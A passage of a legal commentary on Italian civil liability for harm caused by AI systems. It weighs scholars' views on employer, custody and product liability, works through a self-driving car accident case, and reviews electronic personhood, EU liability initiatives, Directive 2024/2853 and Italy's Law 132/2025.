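Ruffolo excludes arts. 2047 and 2048, on people lacking capacity and on minors, because they concern specifically human wrongdoers, even though a system that learns is in some ways like a pupil. He also excludes art. 2049, on employers, even though a system that carries out tasks for a business is like an employee. Under that article, an employer answers for an employee's unlawful act, which Ruffolo connects with human free will and not with intelligence alone. He thinks a machine cannot act intentionally or negligently in the human sense. Cerea also opposes applying these three articles by analogy, which she calls an avoidable distortion of them.

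The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner takes the opposite approach in *Soggetti giuridici digitali?* (2019). He would give software agents partial legal capacity and treat them as digital employees, so that whoever uses an agent is strictly liable for its wrongful decisions. He starts from German law, where a victim often has to prove fault and an employer can escape liability by showing that it chose the employee carefully. Teubner also thinks that liability for dangerous objects overlooks the special feature of these systems, that people delegate decisions to them.

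Procida Mirabelli di Lauro shares Teubner's aim but thinks Italy does not need the theory. Under art. 2049, employers cannot use the excuse available under German law, so the article would work better than its German equivalent if Italian lawyers accepted partial capacity for software. But art. 2051 makes the same person liable without any fiction about the machine's status. He adds that Teubner's rule could hurt victims, who would have to prove that the algorithm acted unlawfully. It is also unclear whether the "employee" would be the algorithm, the program or the whole machine.

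Ruffolo's objection to art. 2049, that an AI has no free will, is less secure. He reports that some Italian courts now apply the article when the "employee" is a company, which has no free will either. He could reply that a company acts through human beings, but he also says that the law increasingly judges fault by objective standards. If a court can decide that a driver was not careful enough without examining his state of mind, it could judge a self-driving car the same way.

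The stronger argument is that art. 2051 usually makes art. 2049 unnecessary. That argument weakens when a software agent causes harm through a decision, for example by publishing a false accusation against someone. Such harm looks much more like an employee's mistake than like damage done by a thing in someone's custody. Art. 2049 also has no fortuitous-event defence, so it could help a victim whose claim under art. 2051 would fail. Ruffolo mainly treats proposals to extend employers' liability to machines that replace human labour as arguments for new law.

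### One accident and five defendants

Suppose a self-driving car hits a woman crossing the road outside the marked crossing, causing her a loss of €200,000. The car is at level 3 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of automation, which means it drives itself in some conditions but the driver must take over when alerted. The driver has borrowed the car from its owner and is reading messages. The carmaker bought the learning algorithm from one company and paid another to train it. The training data contained few people crossing outside marked crossings, so the car recognises her too late and gives the driver no warning.

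| Defendant | Basis of the claim | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Art. 2054, first and fourth paragraphs | Whether he did everything possible to avoid the accident, and whether the car had a construction defect |
| Owner | Art. 2054, third and fourth paragraphs | Little, because he lent the car willingly and also answers for construction defects |
| Carmaker | Product liability, perhaps also art. 2050 | Whether the failure to recognise her is a defect |
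| Algorithm author | Algorithm liability, as maker of a component | Whether a court accepts the theory, and whether the fault lay only in the training |
| Trainer | Art. 2043, perhaps also art. 2050 or 2051 | Whether it chose the data carelessly, carried on a dangerous activity or still had custody |

Ruffolo argues that at levels 2 and 3 a driver must pay at least as much attention as in an ordinary car, although this may be harder when there is less to do. That is severe at level 3, where the system is designed to let the driver look away until it alerts him to take over. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro would hold the driver responsible only to the extent that he still had to monitor the system or take over. As automation increases, he expects liability to move to the keeper, who will often be a company leasing the car, and in practice to the keeper's insurer.

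Ruffolo would count the human in command as the driver even in a fully automated (level 5) vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 weakens this argument, because an automated driving system that meets the applicable rules now satisfies the requirement.

Ruffolo notes that drivers and owners bear heavier liability for construction defects under art. 2054 than the manufacturer does, because theirs covers damage to business property and the development-risk defence does not apply. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro calls the provision nonsense because it makes motorists pay for mistakes made in a factory. He mentions a proposal to remove this liability by interpretation, or to use the insurance code to bring the manufacturer into the case. The provision does help the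 victim, who can recover from the owner even if the carmaker proves that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The woman's carelessness is unlikely to defeat her claim. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro reports that a pedestrian's imprudence almost never fully releases the driver from liability. Under the custody rule, the Court of Cassation held in 2017 (no. 25837) that a victim's negligence excludes liability only if the keeper could not reasonably have expected it. People cross roads in the wrong place every day, so a keeper can reasonably expect it. A court can still reduce her compensation under art. 1227 of the civil code, and a 20% reduction would leave her with €160,000.

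If all five defendants are liable, each owes her the full €160,000, and she can collect it from whichever of them is easiest to sue. In practice she would probably claim from the car's insurer. The defendants then settle the shares among themselves:

| Defendant | If the court can assess the shares | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | €80,000 (50%) | €32,000 |
| Algorithm author | €32,000 (20%) | €32,000 |
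| Trainer | €32,000 (20%) | €32,000 |
| Driver | €16,000 (10%) | €32,000 |
| Owner | €0 | €32,000 |

The percentages are invented, but the equal division in the last column is a real risk. An owner who only lent his car could end up paying as much as the company that built it. Better records would help reduce this risk, and Procida Mirabelli di Lauro would require manufacturers to install black boxes that transmit data on how the car was driving.

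The case changes if the car could have avoided her only by driving off a cliff. Ruffolo argues that the defence of necessity lets a driver save himself, and that no manufacturer may impose a "heroic" choice on him. A car programmed to sacrifice its occupants could be defective, because someone could murder them by stepping in front of it near a cliff. He is less sure that necessity can justify a choice programmed years in advance, because the defence requires a danger that is already present. He relies on the criminal code and does not discuss art. 2045 of the civil code, which still entitles a person harmed by an act of necessity to an indemnity that the judge considers fair.

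### Insurance and a compensation fund

Ruffolo would keep carmakers' strict liability unchanged, and he warns that moving product risks to owners or users would discourage people from buying the cars. But the construction-defect rule he relies on puts those risks on owners, at least until the owner's insurer recovers the money from the manufacturer.

He therefore suggests compulsory insurance that covers accidents as well as liability, so that victims would receive something, though perhaps less than their full loss, even when nobody is liable. His alternative is a fund financed by certain producers through contributions or a levy. The ministry experts proposed both compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a national guarantee fund for harm that no policy covers. Italy took a small step in this direction with its 2018 decree on road tests of automated vehicles, which requires insurance cover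 of at least four times the minimum for the same vehicle without the technology.

Procida Mirabelli di Lauro goes further, because he thinks paying the victim efficiently matters more than finding the responsible person. He cites older American studies which found that for every dollar that reached a victim, the liability system spent another $1.07 in traffic cases and $1.25 in cases about defective products. Litigating an accident with five defendants and an algorithm that nobody can fully explain is likely to be expensive too. For self-driving cars and medical robots, he favours liability insurance based on absolute liability, which would deny the defendant even the defence of a fortuitous event. Judges could not introduce either his scheme or Ruffolo's by interpretation, since no reading of art. 2051 or art. 2054 can create a duty to insure or a fund to pay victims when nobody is liable.

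## Electronic personhood and new legislation, 2017 to 2026

In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several options for compensating damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating the damage they caused. Ruffolo calls this idea simplistic and thinks it would leave victims worse off.

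### A machine with its own assets

A machine can pay only out of assets that someone has given it. If the machine alone is liable, the victim can recover no more than those assets and cannot claim from the producer, owner or keeper, who usually have more money. Suppose the self-driving car that hit the woman outside the crossing were a legal person with a fund of €50,000. She could collect at most €50,000 of the €160,000 due to her, whereas existing law lets her claim the whole sum from any liable defendant.

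This objection assumes that the machine is the only defendant. Ruffolo himself accepts that the machine's liability would not automatically exclude claims against the producer, keeper or trainer. Personhood would then not harm victims, but it would add little, because a legislature can set up a compensation fund without making the machine a person. The Roman law scholar M. Floriana Cursi (2026), in *IA*, makes the same point and considers electronic personhood more an apparent solution than a real one.

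Ruffolo also sees a problem with fault, because art. 2043 requires the victim to prove intent or negligence, which a machine can hardly have in the human sense. If courts ignored that requirement for machines, a patient injured by a robot surgeon could recover damages where the patient of an equally careful human surgeon could not. If they invented a robotic form of negligence, identical injuries could still lead to different results. This inequality is less troubling than he suggests, because the law already treats different risks differently. A pedestrian hit by a car, for example, has an easier claim than one knocked over by a jogger. The cap on assets is the better reason to reject the 2017 idea.

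### Slaves and their separate fund

Ruffolo compares AI systems with Roman slaves, who were property but whose human intelligence their owners used to run businesses. An owner could put a slave in charge of a shop or give him a *peculium*, a separate fund to trade with. If the owner had not authorised a deal, the other party could generally recover from the owner only up to the value of that fund. Ruffolo thinks electronic personhood would limit recovery in the same way. He concludes that victims were better off when someone else was liable for the slave's conduct without such a limit, and that the same would be true for victims of AI today.

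Cursi considers the comparison between AI systems and Roman slaves inadequate. Roman jurists placed slaves under the law of things even though they were persons, while an AI system is a thing that sometimes behaves like a person. The owner answered for a slave's wrong only if the slave had acted with intent or negligence, so the slave model also depends on a human state of mind. The owner could then either pay the penalty or hand the slave over to the victim. Being property was not the reason slaves escaped direct liability, because a free son under his father's authority escaped it too, and modern law has nothing like that authority.

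She traces strict liability to other parts of Roman law. If something thrown from a building injured a passer-by, the victim could sue the occupier without finding out who threw it. Ship operators, innkeepers and stable keepers were also liable for theft and damage by their staff. Jurists presumed that these defendants had chosen or supervised people badly, and did not let them prove otherwise.

Cursi's criticism is serious for anyone who derives the legal status of AI from slavery. It weakens Ruffolo's argument less, because he uses the slave mainly to argue against personhood. Cursi also cites him on the danger of a capped fund. Her falling-object rule would support his argument better than the slave analogy does. Under that rule, the occupier controls a place and must pay for harm that comes from it even if no one proves fault, much as a keeper must under art. 2051.

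### Personhood as protection

Ruffolo takes personhood more seriously as a way of protecting machines. He expects society to recognise some AI systems as beings eventually, and thinks the open question is probably when. He sees a partial precedent in animals, which are still property but are increasingly protected by law as sentient. He does not settle what would qualify a machine. Self-awareness or emotion might matter, or the ability to decide and communicate might be enough, as Teubner proposes. He thinks people would have an ethical duty to grant AI at least partial personality if it became generally intelligent.

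The protection he proposes is rather thin. He would allow measures to restrain, modify or even delete a dangerous machine without a finding of fault, because human safety comes first. This seems to leave little dignity to a being that has done nothing blameworthy.

His more practical suggestion for current machines is that courts should be able to stop or correct a dangerous system, with orders that bind both its owner and anyone else responsible for it. This would usefully supplement compensation, which does not by itself stop a faulty system from injuring the next person.

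### From the 2020 resolution to a withdrawn proposal

In October 2020 the European Parliament reversed its position. It stated in a new resolution that legal personality for AI was unnecessary and that liability rules worked well and did not need a complete revision. Ruffolo cites the resolution as a sign that European opinion had moved towards his own.

Ruffolo is only partly right. The resolution also called for specific adjustments so that victims would not go without compensation, and the Parliament attached a draft regulation to it. The draft made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, required them to carry insurance, and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury. The Parliament therefore wanted a new statute on a point he would leave to arts. 2050 and 2051. The cap also shows that a statute can limit compensation without making the machine a person.

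The Commission chose a milder approach in its September 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive, which kept fault as the basis of liability and made it easier for victims to prove their case. As Cursi describes it, victims could obtain information from the providers of high-risk systems, and courts could presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission did not reverse the burden of proof, because it feared discouraging innovation. It left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a possible second stage.

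In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal left claims against hospitals, employers and other users of AI largely to national law. Italian judges are therefore free to apply arts. 2050 and 2051 to those users, as Ruffolo wants, but no European rule eases proof when a claim depends on fault.

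### The new rules on defective products

The reform that survived is *Direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability directive. Lo Coco notes in *La nuova direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Italian cabinet gave preliminary approval to a draft decree on 4 August 2026, and the government sent it to parliament three days later as Atto del Governo 434. The Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026) reproduces the text.

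On 16 September, the Chamber's justice committee heard from consumer representatives, lawyers and law professors about the draft (Radio Radicale, *Commissione Giustizia della Camera*, 2026). Final adoption was still unconfirmed on 5 December, four days before the deadline, and the final text may differ from the August draft.

The draft would replace the whole product liability title of the Consumer Code. On several points it reaches the results that Ruffolo had reached by interpretation:

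| Question | Ruffolo's reading of the old law | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes | Yes, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity |
| Can a component be intangible? | Yes, including a self-learning algorithm | Yes, and its maker is liable if it made the product defective and the manufacturer controlled its integration |
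| Does later learning matter to defectiveness? | Yes, because the producer should have built in limits | Yes, judges consider the effects of continued learning |
| Does an undiscoverable defect excuse the producer? | Yes under product liability, but art. 2050 may still apply | Yes, but the relevant knowledge may include what emerged after sale |
| Can the victim rely on other liability rules? | Yes | Yes |

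The directive's recitals come close to Ruffolo's argument about the missing block. Under them, people are entitled to expect designers to prevent software and its algorithms from behaving hazardously, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This helps victims more than Ruffolo's narrower argument because they need not identify which block was missing.

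The draft decree also deals with products that become dangerous after sale. While a product remains under the manufacturer's control, the producer could no longer argue that a defect probably arose after sale if the defect comes from software or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, so a car that receives software over the internet could remain under its control for years. This solution is simpler than Ruffolo's argument about the missing block and also covers flaws that first appear in an update.

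The draft also improves the injured person's position when hacking is involved. An attack might free a keeper from liability under art. 2051, but it does not reduce the producer's liability under the draft if the attack and a defect together caused the harm. The woman hit by the car could therefore still recover from the carmaker if a hacker had exploited a flaw in the car's security.

### The author of a bare algorithm and the trainer

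The new directive supports holding an algorithm's author liable only when the author supplies more than an idea. Under its recitals, information is not a product, and product liability does not cover source code alone. Ruffolo defines an algorithm as a formula or the description of a procedure, which is even less like a product than source code is. But the recitals treat software developers, including AI system providers, as manufacturers.

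A researcher who publishes a new learning method is therefore very unlikely to be liable as a producer. But a company that sells the carmaker a working program based on that method is a component manufacturer, and the victim can sue it directly. In practice, this gives Ruffolo most of what he wanted, because carmakers mostly buy software rather than formulas. It does not support his broader claim that the algorithm, as an intellectual creation, is a separate component for which its author is liable.

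The draft allows a manufacturer to agree in advance not to recover its losses from a micro or small enterprise that supplied the software. Even then, the victim can still sue that enterprise.

Trainers are in a mixed position. The draft does not mention them by name, but its categories cover several of the things they do:

- **Supplying a trained model:** a company that delivers a working model has developed software and is probably a manufacturer.
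- **Continuing to train a product in use:** this may be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The draft treats such a service as a component.
- **Retraining someone else's product:** a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes its manufacturer.
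- **Training a model once for the manufacturer:** if the trainer only performs work on the manufacturer's own system before sale, it probably still provides an ordinary service outside the regime.

Product liability also still does not cover an owner who teaches a household robot bad habits. Ruffolo's use of art. 2051 remains necessary for that owner and for many businesses that merely use AI systems.

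### What interpretation could not do about proof

Procida Mirabelli di Lauro relied on the Court of Justice's 2017 vaccine judgment to ease the victim's burden of proof, but the same judgment barred judges from treating causation as established whenever certain predetermined facts were present, because the 1985 directive placed that burden on the victim. No interpretation of the Italian code could remove this limit, so general presumptions in product cases required new legislation.

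Under the draft, the woman suing the carmaker must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, for example that the car was driving itself and gave no warning. The judge then orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its driving logs and records of how it tested the car with pedestrians. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.

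If the company does not disclose the evidence, the judge presumes that the car was defective. The judge also presumes a defect if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the accident in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the judge presumes that it caused her injuries if they are of a kind consistent with it.

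The judge can also presume the defect, the causal link or both when the company discloses everything but nobody can make sense of it. Technical complexity must make proof excessively difficult, and the claimant must show that what she cannot prove is likely. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and do not require a claimant to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions, so the claimant's burden of proof is lighter but does not move entirely to the company.

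Italian procedure already had a weaker version of disclosure. Under art. 210 of the code of civil procedure, a judge can order a party to produce documents. If the party refuses without good reason, the judge can fine it up to €3,000 and draw an unfavourable inference. A manufacturer facing a large claim might prefer the fine and the risk of that inference to disclosure. The draft's presumption of defect makes refusal much riskier.

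The draft also presumes a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one that a court has already found defective. The directive's recitals accept a similar inference for products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, but the draft applies it to all products. The presumption could help later victims of a faulty car model, but it is less convincing for robots that have learned different things since leaving the factory. Manufacturers may also object that Italy has gone beyond the directive, which bars stricter national rules.

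Cevolani's *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi* (2025) finds that the directive largely follows the old regime and mainly changes the rules on digital products and proof. Ruffolo anticipated much of the change on digital products, and he had always allowed for additions to product liability. But the changes on proof are more than marginal clarifications, because they may decide whether a claim succeeds when the claimant cannot see inside a neural network.

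### Development risk and art. 2050 again

The draft keeps the development-risk defence, but it refers to knowledge both when the product went on the market and while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Suppose a company sells a robot in 2027, researchers discover how to detect its flaw in 2028, and the robot injures someone in 2029. The old rule let the company rely on what was knowable in 2027, but under the new one it will probably lose the defence if it could still update the robot in 2028. The word "or" between the two periods leaves some room for argument, but the addition would be pointless if manufacturers could choose the more convenient date.

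Producers are still not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered before the accident. The directive allows states to remove this defence for specific categories of product when the public interest justifies it, but Italy's draft keeps it for AI. Ruffolo's attempt to impose liability for the same harm through art. 2050 is therefore harder to defend, because the government has reconsidered the defence and kept it.

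Ruffolo can point to two provisions in the draft decree that preserve the victim's rights under other laws, in wording broad enough to include art. 2050. But the directive preserves non-contractual claims only on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, and Italian judges must read the decree in line with the directive. An art. 2050 claim based on probable hidden defects therefore faces the same European objection as before.

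Existing rules are still needed for many other kinds of harm. The draft abolishes the €387 threshold for property damage and covers the loss of non-professional data. It still excludes lost job opportunities, damage to property used only for business, and damage to reputation that causes no medically verifiable injury.

### Law 132/2025 and the Italian courts

Italy's general AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), known as Law 132/2025, does not contain a complete liability regime. Art. 24 empowers the government to write rules protecting victims in civil liability cases, including special rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk categories. Ruffolo also wanted those categories to affect civil liability, through the existing art. 2050. Parliament accepted the connection but thought new rules might be needed to make it work.

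The law gave the government twelve months to use that power. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Consiglio ministri* reported that the cabinet agenda for 4 August 2026 included a separate decree adapting Italian law to the AI Act. The decree's title mentions the powers of national authorities and the use of AI in education and training, but not civil liability. Unless a different decree addresses civil liability, a person suing the user of an AI system must rely on the ordinary rules of proof.

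Italian courts have dealt with harmful algorithms, but on other legal grounds. In December 2020 a court in Bologna applied discrimination law and ordered the delivery company Deliveroo to pay trade unions €50,000 because its ranking system disadvantaged riders who missed shifts for protected reasons, including strikes. None of the Italian precedents Ruffolo uses for arts. 2050 and 2051 involves a self-learning system. His reading therefore has no known precedent on AI, though lower courts may have decided such a case without publishing the judgment.

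Under Law 132/2025, the ordinary tribunals hear disputes about how an AI system works, even when the sum is small enough for a justice of the peace. They will need the old product liability law for years, because the draft decree applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the previous rules, which allow claims for up to ten years after marketing. A product first sold on 9 December itself falls into neither group, a gap that the draft copies from the directive.

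If Italy misses the deadline, victims cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret Italian law in line with it as far as the wording allows. They could easily treat software as a product, as Ruffolo has long argued, but they would struggle to apply the new presumptions, because the Consumer Code requires the victim to prove the defect.
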